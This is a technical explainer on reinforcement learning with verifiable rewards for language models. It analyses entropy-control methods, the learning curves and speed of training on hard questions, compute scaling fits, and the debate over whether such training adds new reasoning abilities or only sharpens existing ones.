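Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies aimed at the small share of tokens that lower entropy most. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty only to them. verl's *Recipe* (2025) gives the average scores on seven sets of maths problems:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
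| GRPO with a higher upper limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Later comparisons were less favourable. Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, trained two models of about 7 billion parameters and averaged their accuracy over six sets of maths problems:

| Method | Olmo 3 | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|
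| GRPO | 43.0% | 45.4% |
| Entropy bonus | 42.4% | 43.0% |
| Higher temperature when entropy falls | 41.5% | 45.8% |
| KL-Cov | 42.3% | 45.1% |
| C3PO | 44.0% | 46.9% |

In the Olmo runs, the checker failed to extract an answer from more responses when the temperature was raised than with GRPO. The entropy bonus kept responses well formed later in training, but the extra variety it produced was mostly wrong answers.

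Temperature is an imprecise way to vary answers. In the example sum, raising it from 1 to 2 adds about twice as much probability to 715, the least plausible mistake, as to the correct answer. No temperature above zero changes the order of the answers, so 75 always stays the most likely. Venkatkrishna and colleagues propose C3PO, which instead makes small random changes to the model's parameters and samples each group from four altered copies. This can change the order, and it more often found a correct response to questions on which every GRPO response had failed.

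*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found no consistent link between entropy and final accuracy across several methods. With one method, entropy fell almost to zero, but a 7-billion-parameter model still scored 71.0% on a set of 500 MATH problems, compared with 77.2% for the best method. In a Clip-Cov run on a model of the same size, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 updates. Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a boxed answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Almost every response then failed, which left the model little to learn from.

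Verma recommends Clip-Cov from practical experience but reports similar limits. In runs without it, entropy stayed high while accuracy kept rising and falling. In some other runs, entropy was low while the model made useful progress. Verma advises always reading entropy alongside test accuracy.

### What current recipes keep

Published recipes for training on checkable answers generally keep clipping, often with the higher upper limit. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) uses DAPO's objective in every reinforcement learning stage, so that a rare successful bug fix can have a large effect. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) also builds on DAPO. The higher limit makes no difference when training makes only one update per batch, because the ratio is then always 1.

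Many of these recipes leave out the KL penalty. *DAPO* argues that a model learning to write long reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so there is no need to keep it close. Venkatkrishna and colleagues also omit the penalty but keep clipping. The argument is weaker for training on human preferences, where developers want to adjust a model's behaviour without changing it much, and where a learned reward model may be reliable only for responses like those it was trained on.

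## How accuracy changes over many trials

A training run makes hundreds or thousands of updates. For a single question, the update formulas predict that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve. It stays nearly flat, rises steeply, then levels off near 1. How long it stays flat at first depends heavily on how often the model was right at the start.

### One right answer and one wrong one

Suppose the model chooses between one right answer and one wrong one, and gives the right one with probability p. Training can change only one parameter, the log-odds of the right answer:

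z = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

The log-odds are 0 when p is 0.50, −1.4 when it is 0.20 and −6.9 when it is 0.001. If z rises by a small amount, p rises by p × (1 − p) times that amount. With scores of 1 and 0, the average score is p itself, so the average update raises z by the learning rate times p × (1 − p). Combining the two gives

dp/dt = p(1 − p) × p(1 − p) = p²(1 − p)²

One unit of time t is one update at a learning rate of 1, or ten updates at a learning rate of 0.1. The equation describes the average course of training when each update is small.

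| Accuracy | Increase in accuracy per unit of time | Information in one score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.01 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.08 bits |
| 0.20 | 0.026 | 0.72 bits |
| 0.50 | 0.063 | 1.00 bits |
| 0.90 | 0.008 | 0.47 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.08 bits |

Progress is slow at low accuracy for two reasons. The model rarely produces a right answer for the software to reinforce, and a given change in the log-odds barely moves a probability that is close to 0. (The example sum starts slightly faster, at 0.038 per unit, because training moves four logits instead of one parameter.)

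Solving the equation gives the time needed to get from one accuracy to another. It is the difference between the values of

1 ÷ (1 − p) − 1 ÷ p + 2 log(p ÷ (1 − p))

at the end and at the start. To reach an accuracy of 0.90, the model needs about 20 units from 0.20, 121 from 0.01 and 1,026 from 0.001. Almost all of the extra time goes on the flat part. Starting from 0.001, accuracy takes 1,000 units to reach 0.10 and then only 27 more to reach 0.90. Getting from 0.90 to 0.99 takes another 95.

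Accuracy rises suddenly because each success makes the next one come sooner. At an accuracy of 0.001, the first right answer takes 1,000 attempts on average. With plain REINFORCE and a learning rate of 1, that success adds about 1 to the log-odds, making the right answer about 2.7 times as likely. The next success then takes about 370 attempts, the one after that 135, then 50, then 18. Nearly two thirds of the total wait comes before the first success, and the accuracy curve stays flat during that time.

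### What dividing by the standard deviation gains

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which is √(p(1 − p)) in a very large group. The average update to z is then √(p(1 − p)) instead of p(1 − p), and the learning curve follows

dp/dt = (p(1 − p))^1.5

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this equation, written for the probability of a wrong answer, and solve it exactly. In terms of the right answer, their solution says that the quantity

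φ = (2p − 1) ÷ √(p(1 − p))

rises by exactly half a unit per unit of time. At an accuracy of 0.20, φ is −1.5, and at 0.90 it is 2.67, so the journey takes 2 × 4.17 = 8.3 units.

From a low starting accuracy the saving looks enormous, but most of it disappears when groups are small:

| Starting accuracy | Time to 0.90, no division | Divided, very large groups | Divided, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
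| 0.20 | 20 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 121 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 1,026 | 68 | 390 |

To see why, take a group of G responses with k correct. The update to z is the group's standard deviation, √(k(G − k)) ÷ G. If p is much smaller than 1 ÷ G, nearly every group has either no correct response, which produces no update, or exactly one. A group has one correct response with probability of about G × p, and its update is √(G − 1) ÷ G. The average is therefore

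G × p × √(G − 1) ÷ G = p × √(G − 1)

Without the division, the average update at a low accuracy p is about p. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the speed by √(G − 1), which is 2.6 for groups of eight and 7.9 for groups of 64, however rare the right answer is. The full gain is a factor of 1 ÷ √p, or 32 at an accuracy of 0.001, but it requires groups much larger than 1 ÷ p, which here means many thousands of responses to a single question.

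Very large groups would also use responses inefficiently. With groups of eight, 390 updates use about 3,100 responses, whereas 68 updates with groups of 10,000 use 680,000. Larger groups make each update less noisy, so a developer could raise the learning rate somewhat, but hardly by enough to offset the extra responses.

### How little one score tells the model

At an accuracy of 0.20, a right/wrong score carries 0.72 bits of information, as calculated in an earlier section. At 0.01 it carries 0.08 bits, because the result is almost always the same. Nine such scores therefore carry as much information as one at 0.20. At 0.001, it takes about 88 attempts to get one bit.

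A right/wrong score carries at most one bit, so R1-Zero's 5.3 million trials gave it at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, or roughly 0.7 megabytes. That is tiny compared with the size of the model. The large effect of so little information is less puzzling if training mostly makes the model use abilities it already has. The next section covers that possibility and experiments that train on a single problem.

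Rad and colleagues conclude from their equation that this kind of training can't reliably take a model beyond what it could do at the start, because a right answer that starts with probability 0 stays at 0. The softmax function never gives a probability of exactly 0, though, so the practical limit is how many attempts a developer can run. Their equation also treats every question separately, but training a real model on other questions can raise the probability of an answer it has never produced.

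### How easier questions unlock harder ones

In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen2.5-1.5B on multiplication problems of different lengths. When trained only on products of two 3-digit numbers, or only on products of two 4-digit numbers, the model passed an accuracy of 0.9 within 100 steps. When trained only on products of two 5-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for 1,000 steps.

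When training mixed numbers of different lengths, the model learned the short multiplications first, and the longer ones then became learnable, although nobody had arranged the questions in order of difficulty. Accuracy on harder multiplications rose steadily when the mixture covered the range of lengths without large gaps. When there were large gaps, accuracy on the hardest ones either stayed near zero for long periods before jumping or never improved.

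The paper explains this with a puzzle in which the model starts from a given state and must apply L operations in the correct order. The model can already carry out each operation perfectly, so it only has to learn which one comes next. The operations are chosen so that a wrong order almost never leads to the right final state, so a correct answer is good evidence that the steps were correct. Huang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE can learn short sequences from final scores alone. Beyond a certain length, the gradient at the start of training becomes exponentially small. Supervised training on written solutions can teach longer sequences because it gives feedback on every step.

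A much simpler calculation shows how short problems can help. Suppose the model gets each step of a problem right with probability a, and a problem with L steps scores 1 only if every step is right, so that accuracy is a^L. If the log-odds of a single step is the only parameter, the average push on it is

L × a^L × (1 − a)

| Chance of getting one step right | Push from 2-step problems | Push from 20-step problems | Push from 200-step problems |
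|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.00000001 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

At the start, the model has a 0.50 chance of getting each step right, so it solves about one 20-step problem in a million. Training only on 20-step problems would take about 12,000 units of time to raise the chance of a correct step to 0.90. Training on two-step problems takes 9 units, after which the model solves 12% of 20-step problems. Training on 20-step problems then raises the chance of a correct step from 0.90 to 0.99 in about 9 more units, and accuracy on 200-step problems rises from less than one in a billion to 13%.

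Without the 20-step problems, the 2-step problems alone take 49 units to produce the same improvement, because the model already gets most of them right and learns less and less from them. Accuracy on 200-step problems stays below 0.05 for the first 30 units, then climbs quickly. A gap in the range of difficulty is enough to produce a long plateau followed by a jump, even though the underlying skill improves the whole time.

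This calculation assumes that every problem depends on the same skill. If problems of different difficulty need different skills, easy ones can't help in this way and may do harm. In the earlier example of a parameter that added a carry to every sum, progress on one kind of sum made the model worse at another. Huang and colleagues also cite evidence that learning carries over only partly between levels of difficulty, so they prefer a broad mixture of questions to a narrow band of easy or hard ones.

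Another approach is to make the questions harder as the model improves. *RLVE* (2025) does this with programs that generate problems, such as arrays of numbers to sort. The method raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on six reasoning tests by 3.37 percentage points, even though the model had already been through long reinforcement learning. Continuing the original training raised the average by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing power. The comparison suggests that the original questions had become a poor match for the model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adjusting difficulty, because the new questions were also of different kinds.

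### Which questions improve

Average accuracy can rise without any progress on the hardest questions. Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, split one such curve by question difficulty. The curve tracked the AIME 2025 accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model during reinforcement learning on maths. He labelled a question hard if the starting model had failed it in all 32 attempts, and divided the rest evenly into medium and easy. The starting model's accuracy was 0% on the hard questions, 3.8% on the medium ones and 22.7% on the easy ones.

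Most of the improvement came from the easy questions, which the model solved sometimes before training and most of the time after it. Accuracy on the hard questions barely improved, and at the end of training the model still failed all 32 attempts on most of them. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew Effect, after the saying that the rich get richer.

As with the Big-Math problems, failing every attempt at a question doesn't mean the model can't answer it. The hard set should contain some questions that the model failed by chance, so measured accuracy should rise a little on a second test even without training. The small size of the actual rise makes the finding more convincing, though AIME has only 30 questions.

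The simple learning curve predicts a strong effect of this kind. In the time that a question takes to go from 22.7% to 80%, the other two would move as follows:

| Starting accuracy | No division | Divided, very large groups |
|---|---|---|
| 22.7% | 80% | 80% |
| 3.8% | 6.5% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 0.101% | 0.12% |

The AIME questions weren't in the training data, so training could change the model's accuracy on them only through parameters that also affect its answers to the training questions. The pattern on a test set therefore needn't match the table closely. This does mean that a rising average is weak evidence about the questions a developer may care about most, and that it is worth recording accuracy separately for each question or level of difficulty.

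Noukhovitch proposes a remedy called Never Give Up and tests it on maths and code. Other researchers have tackled hard questions by giving the model hints or giving those questions more weight.

### Giving hints

A hint can make a right answer common enough to reinforce. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) start with a pass without hints over all the questions. They divide each question's written solution into equal pieces. If every attempt at a question fails, the model sees one more piece on the next pass, and if any attempt succeeds, it sees one fewer.

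On each pass, the model first answers without the hint, and the software updates it on those attempts as usual. The model then tries again with the hint. If a hinted response scores higher than every unhinted one, the software trains the model to produce that response to the original question without the hint. Removing the hint keeps the model from learning to depend on help it won't have later.

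With K attempts per question, the amount of help shrinks on average once accuracy without hints is above

1 − 2^(−1 ÷ K)

For eight attempts, that is 8.3%. At this accuracy, a group of eight is equally likely to contain a success or not.

Suppose the model gets 38 + 47 right once in a thousand attempts on its own, but 30% of the time when it is given the first line of working as a hint ("8 + 7 = 15, write 5 and carry 1"). Sixteen attempts without the hint have a 1.6% chance of including a right answer. If eight of the sixteen include the hint, the chance rises to 94%.

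Phan and colleagues prove that, as the starting accuracy p falls, the expected time to learn a question grows in proportion to log(1 ÷ p) with their method, and at least in proportion to 1 ÷ p without hints. The log-odds explain the difference. For accuracy to rise from 0.001 to 0.90, the log-odds must rise by 9.1, from −6.9 to 2.2. Each right answer raises them by the learning rate times 1 − p, which is close to the full learning rate when p is small. Right answers are just as useful when they are rare, so almost all of the delay comes from waiting for one, and a hint removes most of that wait.

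The proof assumes that a strong enough hint always gives the model a reasonable chance of success. It also assumes that any response with a right answer is good to learn from, which is doubtful when the model has seen part of the solution, because it can copy a result from the hint without working it out. Training then makes such unexplained leaps more likely. In a controlled simulation, a model trained with ordinary GRPO learned the easy problems but made no progress on the hard ones. Phan and colleagues also report consistent gains over ordinary training for language models and for models that read images.

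*Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested how much a hint should reveal. The model wrote its own hints for problems it had failed on every attempt. Abstract hints, which describe the idea needed, worked best, and revealing the answer made results worse. This fits the concern that a model shown the answer can score 1 by copying it, even if its working is worthless.

### Giving hard questions more weight

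Hints need a written solution or something to base a hint on. A developer who has only the final answers can still increase the updates from hard questions. MaxRL, described earlier, divides the advantages by the group's mean score. In the two-answer model with very large groups, the average update to z is then simply 1 − p, and the learning curve follows

dp/dt = p(1 − p)²

Reaching an accuracy of 0.90 takes about 12 units of time from 0.20, 16 from 0.01 and 18 from 0.001, so the starting accuracy hardly matters. Small groups lose most of the gain, as they do when dividing by the standard deviation. At low accuracy, groups of G multiply the speed by at most G − 1. With groups of eight, the times rise to about 13, 29 and 160. The 160 is still much shorter than the 390 for GRPO, but MaxRL drops groups with no correct response, so a question produces no update until the model has solved it.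 Some of the weightings that Heckel and colleagues tested don't have this limit, because they penalise every response in an all-wrong group.

Heckel and colleagues also looked for the best weights mathematically, by minimising the time needed to raise accuracy to a target with a fixed budget of updates. When right answers are rare and generating responses takes most of the compute, the best weights are larger for hard questions. These weights help less when the model starts at a higher accuracy. This matches their experiments, described earlier, in which such weights helped only models that started with very low accuracy.

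On number puzzles, all the methods improved at about the same pace for the first 150 to 200 steps. The methods that give more weight to hard questions then pulled ahead, while the others stopped improving. This gain came later than the equations suggest, since they predict the largest benefit at the start. Nearly every question was hard at that point, so the extra weight increased almost all the updates together and changed little about their relative size. By step 220, the model solved many puzzles reliably and still failed others almost every time, so the weights determined which puzzles shaped the update.

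### The size of real training runs

Published runs differ widely in how many attempts they use and how they divide them into steps:

| Run | Attempts per step | Steps | Attempts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 | 10,400 | 5.3 million |
| Heckel and colleagues, number puzzles | 8,192 | about 200 | about 1.6 million |
| Silberstein's small model, up to its best version | 256 | 360 | 92,000 |

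The number of training steps is a poor measure of how much practice a model gets. R1-Zero took about 50 times as many steps as the number-puzzle run but made only about three times as many attempts. NVIDIA's *Mastering Agentic Techniques* gives a similar total of about 1.2 million attempts for Nemotron 3 Super, a model trained on 37 sets of tasks with 21 checkers.

Other developers describe a run by the computing it used. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* reports training a 14-billion-parameter model on 24,000 programming problems for four days on 48 NVIDIA B200 processors, or about 4,600 processor-hours. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, rose from 60.79% to 67.87%. The starting model was already good at the task, so the run covered only the upper part of a learning curve.

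### Predicting accuracy from computing power

Developers would like to know from a short run how well a long one will do. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to accuracy R as a function of computing power C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the starting accuracy and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. M is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose accuracy starts at 0.20 with a ceiling of 0.60, B is 1 and M is 1,000 processor-hours. The curve then gives 0.40 after 1,000 hours, 0.56 after 10,000 and 0.596 after 100,000, so the last 90,000 hours add less than four percentage points.

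The study used more than 400,000 processor-hours. For stable training methods, curves fitted to the early part of a run predicted the later part well, including in one run of 100,000 processor-hours. Methods levelled off at different accuracies, so the one ahead after a short run isn't always the best choice for a long one. Many details, including how the software normalises advantages and the order in which it presents questions, mainly affected how quickly accuracy approached its final level.

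The two-answer model gives a similar result for normalisation, since dividing by the standard deviation changes how fast the model learns but not the accuracy it eventually reaches. Late in training, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ t without the division and, as Rad and colleagues show, to 1 ÷ t² with it. These rates correspond to B = 1 and B = 2 in the fitted curve. The B from a real run has no such simple meaning, because the curve averages over many questions that the model learns at different times.

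That averaging may also explain why accuracy often rises by similar amounts each time a developer multiplies the computing power by ten. Without the division, a question with starting accuracy p reaches 0.50 after about 1 ÷ p units of time, so by time t the model has learned most of the questions whose starting accuracy was above 1 ÷ t. If equal numbers of questions start between 0.1 and 0.01, between 0.01 and 0.001, and so on, each tenfold increase in training adds the same number of newly solved questions until no learnable ones remain.

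A fitted ceiling is only as reliable as the part of the curve used to fit it. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 steps of the 5-digit multiplication run would have had a ceiling of zero, yet the mixed runs show that the same kind of question can become learnable once easier ones are added. The ceiling is an estimate of final accuracy for a particular model, set of questions and method, and changing the questions can change it.

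## What the model has learned when its accuracy rises

Suppose a model used to answer 38 + 47 correctly one time in five and now always gets it right. It may have memorised the answer 85, learned a new method for carrying, or started using a method it already had more reliably. The score is 1 in all three cases, so telling them apart requires testing the model on other questions and comparing it with the starting model.

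### Tests that separate the three outcomes

Testing the model on new sums can reveal memorisation. If the model has only memorised the answer 85, its accuracy on 26 + 35 won't have changed. Longer numbers are a stricter test, because a model could memorise the sums of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, but there are about 8 billion pairs of five-digit numbers.

To tell an old method from a new one, researchers let the starting model attempt the same new sums many times and measure pass@k.

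| What the model learned | New sums | Starting model, many attempts at the new sums |
|---|---|---|
| The answer 85 | no better | no particular result |
| To use an old method more reliably | better | sometimes right |
| A new method | better | always wrong |

The pass@k test can give both false positives and false negatives. A program that guesses two-digit numbers at random has a 94% chance of producing the answer 85 at least once in 256 attempts, although it has no method. And if a model uses a sound method only once in 10,000 attempts, the method will appear in a set of 256 attempts less than 3% of the time, so it will look new when training makes it common.

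### Training on a single sum

In *Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the model Qwen2.5-7B on one addition problem with seven-digit numbers in base 7. Digits in base 7 run from 0 to 6, and a column carries when it reaches 7. For example, 38 + 47 = 85 becomes 53 + 65 = 151. They chose this task because such sums are probably rare in the text that models learn from, so the model was unlikely to have memorised them.

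The model couldn't do these sums at first. Its accuracy on the training sum then rose along an S-shaped curve. Around the time of the steep rise, its accuracy on 128 new sums peaked at about 7% (nine sums) and then fell, while the model kept answering the training sum perfectly.

Guessing can't explain nine correct answers, because a sum of this length has hundreds of thousands of possible results. Practice on one sum must have improved something that applies to others, before the model came to rely on memorisation. It is less clear whether this was a new method, because a model that is right once in a thousand attempts has an 88% chance of failing all 128 sums and appearing unable to do them.

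Cai and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a few calculations from quantum physics, which get harder as the number of "loops" in a diagram grows. The training problems had at most two loops. Accuracy rose from 0.9% to 9.5% on three-loop problems and from 0.2% to 1.7% on four-loop problems. Memorised answers can't explain these gains, but accuracy stayed low, so much of the skill did not carry over to problems with more loops.

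### A method the model already had

Researchers can more easily identify what reinforcement learning adds when they control everything the model learned beforehand. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to multiply four-, five- or seven-digit numbers. Some of the 808,000 training examples included full written working, and the rest gave only the answer. The researchers then switched to GRPO.

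When a quarter of the five-digit examples included working, the model's accuracy before GRPO was close to zero under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. GRPO quickly raised it to almost 100%. In some runs, however, the model could already multiply before GRPO when it wrote out the steps. The accuracy of its sampled answers had jumped to about the share of examples with working, because it wrote out the steps only some of the time. Otherwise it guessed the product directly, which almost never works, and greedy decoding always chose the direct guess.

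Sixteen attempts at a sampled accuracy of 25% have a 99% chance of including at least one correct answer, so the pass@k test would have revealed the method before GRPO began.

Tsilivis and colleagues analysed the switch mathematically on a simpler task, in which the model decides whether a quantity is odd or even. Full working always gives the right answer and a direct guess is right half the time. Suppose a share s of responses include working, and each round of training copies only the correct responses. The share with working in the next round is

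s ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ 2) = 2s ÷ (1 + s)

The share of responses that use full working rises from 0.25 to 0.40, 0.57 and then 0.73 over three rounds. Greedy decoding switches to full working once this share passes one third, so the first round raises greedy accuracy from 50% to 100%, while sampled accuracy rises only from 62.5% to 70%. In the example sum, greedy decoding would likewise switch from 75 to 85 once 85 became the more likely answer.

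In the hardest setting, the numbers had seven digits and only 10% of the examples showed working. In all three runs, the model failed to learn from the worked examples in the first stage, so GRPO had no successful method to reinforce.

The results were less clear-cut for Llama models, which had already learned from a large body of text. On GSM8K, GRPO quickly raised accuracy to the level of a model trained on full working, then raised it further. By the end, the responses looked different from the training examples. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the later gains came from what the models had learned in their original training.

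### Starting models catch up with many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied the pass@k test to models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six sets of maths problems, as well as on programming problems and questions about images. They allowed up to 1,024 attempts per question. The trained models did better on single attempts, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts on the Minerva set of maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained one.

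One GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B shows how the gap developed. It used 2,000 competition problems for training and 821 similar ones for testing:

| Training steps | Training questions, pass@1 | Training questions, pass@256 | New questions, pass@1 | New questions, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
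| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 steps, accuracy rose about equally on the training questions and the new ones. It then rose another 16.4 points on the training questions but only 3.2 on the new ones, so most of the later progress was specific to the questions the model was trained on. Meanwhile, pass@256 on the new questions fell by about 5 points, or 43 questions.

Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes the model find solutions more efficiently but adds no new ways of reasoning. Other researchers call this view "sharpening". On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 problems and no others.

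They also used perplexity to measure how predictable the trained model's responses were to the starting model. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −log p over the tokens in a response, where p is the probability the starting model gives each token. A low value means the text is predictable to that model. The trained model's responses to two AIME problems had perplexities as low as those of the starting model's most typical responses.

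This evidence is weaker than it seems, because an average over tokens can hide how unlikely a decisive token was. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a single token with probability 0.0001 raises the perplexity by less than 1%, but it makes the whole response 10,000 times less likely than if that token had been certain. The addition experiments with "critical tokens", described earlier, show how much can depend on one token.

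The comparison with distillation, where a model trains on a stronger model's written responses, is more convincing. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its starting model at every number of attempts. The pass@k test can therefore detect when training widens a model's range of abilities.

The fall in pass@256 is less general than the conclusion suggests. Yue and colleagues compared six training methods, and on 500 MATH problems all six scored slightly above the starting model at 256 attempts (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). The penalty-only runs described earlier also kept pass@256 level. The training runs in these experiments were fairly small by later standards, and the researchers left open whether much longer training would change the result.

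### Counting only sound working

A correct final answer after hundreds of attempts may be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the correct one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT) are correct. The chain of thought is the working a model writes before its answer.

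The formula is the same as for ordinary pass@k, but with fewer successes. In the earlier example, 3 of 16 responses to the sum were correct and the estimated pass@8 was 0.90. If only one of the three has sound working, the stricter estimate is 0.50.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by the DAPO recipe. They used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to judge the working in each response several times, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. On ordinary pass@k, the starting model caught up with the trained one, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, which also requires correct working, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems came out after the starting model's training data ended.

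On the other three sets of problems, there was little difference on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the starting model soon found sound solutions, and no improvement on Minerva. The evidence for the reversal therefore comes from one pair of models and 60 competition problems.

The judge's errors could favour either model. If it wrongly approved 5% of flawed working, a model with 100 lucky answers to a question would almost certainly get at least one approved. This would help the starting model, so it can't explain why the trained model did better. But the judge also required complete working, so if the starting model skipped steps, its answers could be rejected even when its reasoning was right.

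Lucky guesses probably don't explain all of the earlier result. Yue and colleagues read the correct responses to the hardest GSM8K questions that the models had solved. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Starting models also caught up with trained models in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes every test by chance.

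Wen and colleagues also explain why scoring only the answer can improve the working. Suppose 12.5% of responses to the example sum have sound working, and 90% of those end in 85, compared with 10% of the rest. Overall accuracy is then 0.20. The average advantage is 0.90 − 0.20 = +0.70 for sound working and 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10 for unsound working. Training therefore makes sound working more common.

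However, 44% of the correct answers in this example come from unsound working, and training makes those responses more likely too. A flawed method that usually gives the right answer would keep becoming more likely, an exception that Wen and colleagues acknowledge. When they repeated the DAPO training, accuracy on most of the easier training questions was close to 100% after 180 steps, but the judge found flawed working in a substantial share of the correct responses.

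### Evidence that training can extend a model's abilities

The dispute continued into 2026. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, calls it "fundamental and unresolved".

A falling average can hide progress on individual questions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) looks only at problems that the starting model failed in all 256 attempts. A noticeable share of these became solvable during training, both among maths problems like those in the training data and in a separate benchmark. When the researchers updated the model only on the questions with the lowest success rates, its overall pass@256 rose above the starting model's. Updates on easier questions could lower pass@256.

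These results count against the strict view that training never adds anything. However, some of the recoveries could be luck, since the starting model may already have had a small chance of solving those problems.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied 13 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, saved between steps 200 and 2,600 of its reinforcement learning. They planted arithmetic mistakes in the model's working and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect them from its internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the main probe scored between 0.80 and 0.84 for every version, with no trend, so training evidently didn't change how clearly the model represented these mistakes. Another probe could tell early versions from late ones with a score of 0.93 using activity at the final answer, but did little better than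 chance using activity at the reasoning steps.

Over the same period, pass@1 on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta say this proves that the knowledge was already there, but their earliest version of the model had been through 200 steps of reinforcement learning. They measured pass@256 on only 128 problems, so its rise amounts to three problems. The probe results are more informative, but they cover one small model and one kind of internal signal.

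*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports a different result. Most of the internal features that it links to reasoning were present from the start and grew stronger, but 13 showed no detectable link to reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end. The paper interprets this change as new reasoning behaviour, but its measurement can't rule out that the model began to use existing features in a new way.

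The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that a model can solve problems it couldn't solve before by becoming more reliable at each step. In the previous section's calculation, raising the chance of a correct step from 0.90 to 0.99 took accuracy on 200-step problems from almost zero to 13%. The pass@k test would count this as a new ability, although the model has only become more reliable at steps it could already carry out.

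This fits the multiplication runs in the previous section, where practice on shorter numbers made it possible for the model to learn to multiply longer ones. Huang and colleagues, who did those runs, also cite a controlled study by Zhang and others. It found real gains mainly when the starting model had room to improve and the questions were just beyond what it could reliably do. So Yue and colleagues' results could differ from later ones partly because the models had different amounts left to learn from the questions.

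### Gains from random and wrong scores

Accuracy on a test can also rise when the scores contain no useful information. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and others first showed in 2025 that models such as Qwen2.5-Math could improve substantially with random or incorrect scores. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three kinds of score taken from that work. The table shows what each would give to answers to the example sum:

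| Score | 85 | 75 | 84 | 715 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 half the time | 1 half the time | 1 half the time | 1 half the time |
| Inverted | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Most common wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With random scores, every answer has an average score of 0.5. No answer is better than average, so the average update is zero by the formula from the earlier section. With the other two, the average update makes 85 less likely. If accuracy still rises on real questions, something other than the score must be causing the rise.

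One explanation is that the model saw the test questions during its original training. Further training of almost any kind might then make it more likely to recall the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that such contamination has made some reinforcement learning results unreliable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* looks for the layers of the network that switch the model to memorised answers. For its tests, it selects questions that the model got wrong before the further training and right afterwards, and treats them all as having leaked into the original data. This assumes part of what the paper sets out to show, because a model can also start getting a question right through better formatting or chance.

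*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers an explanation for the effect of random scores that doesn't depend on leaked questions. It connects the effect to clipping and finds that the updates mainly change entropy. Its training questions come from datasets that aren't among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, though copies may exist elsewhere on the web.

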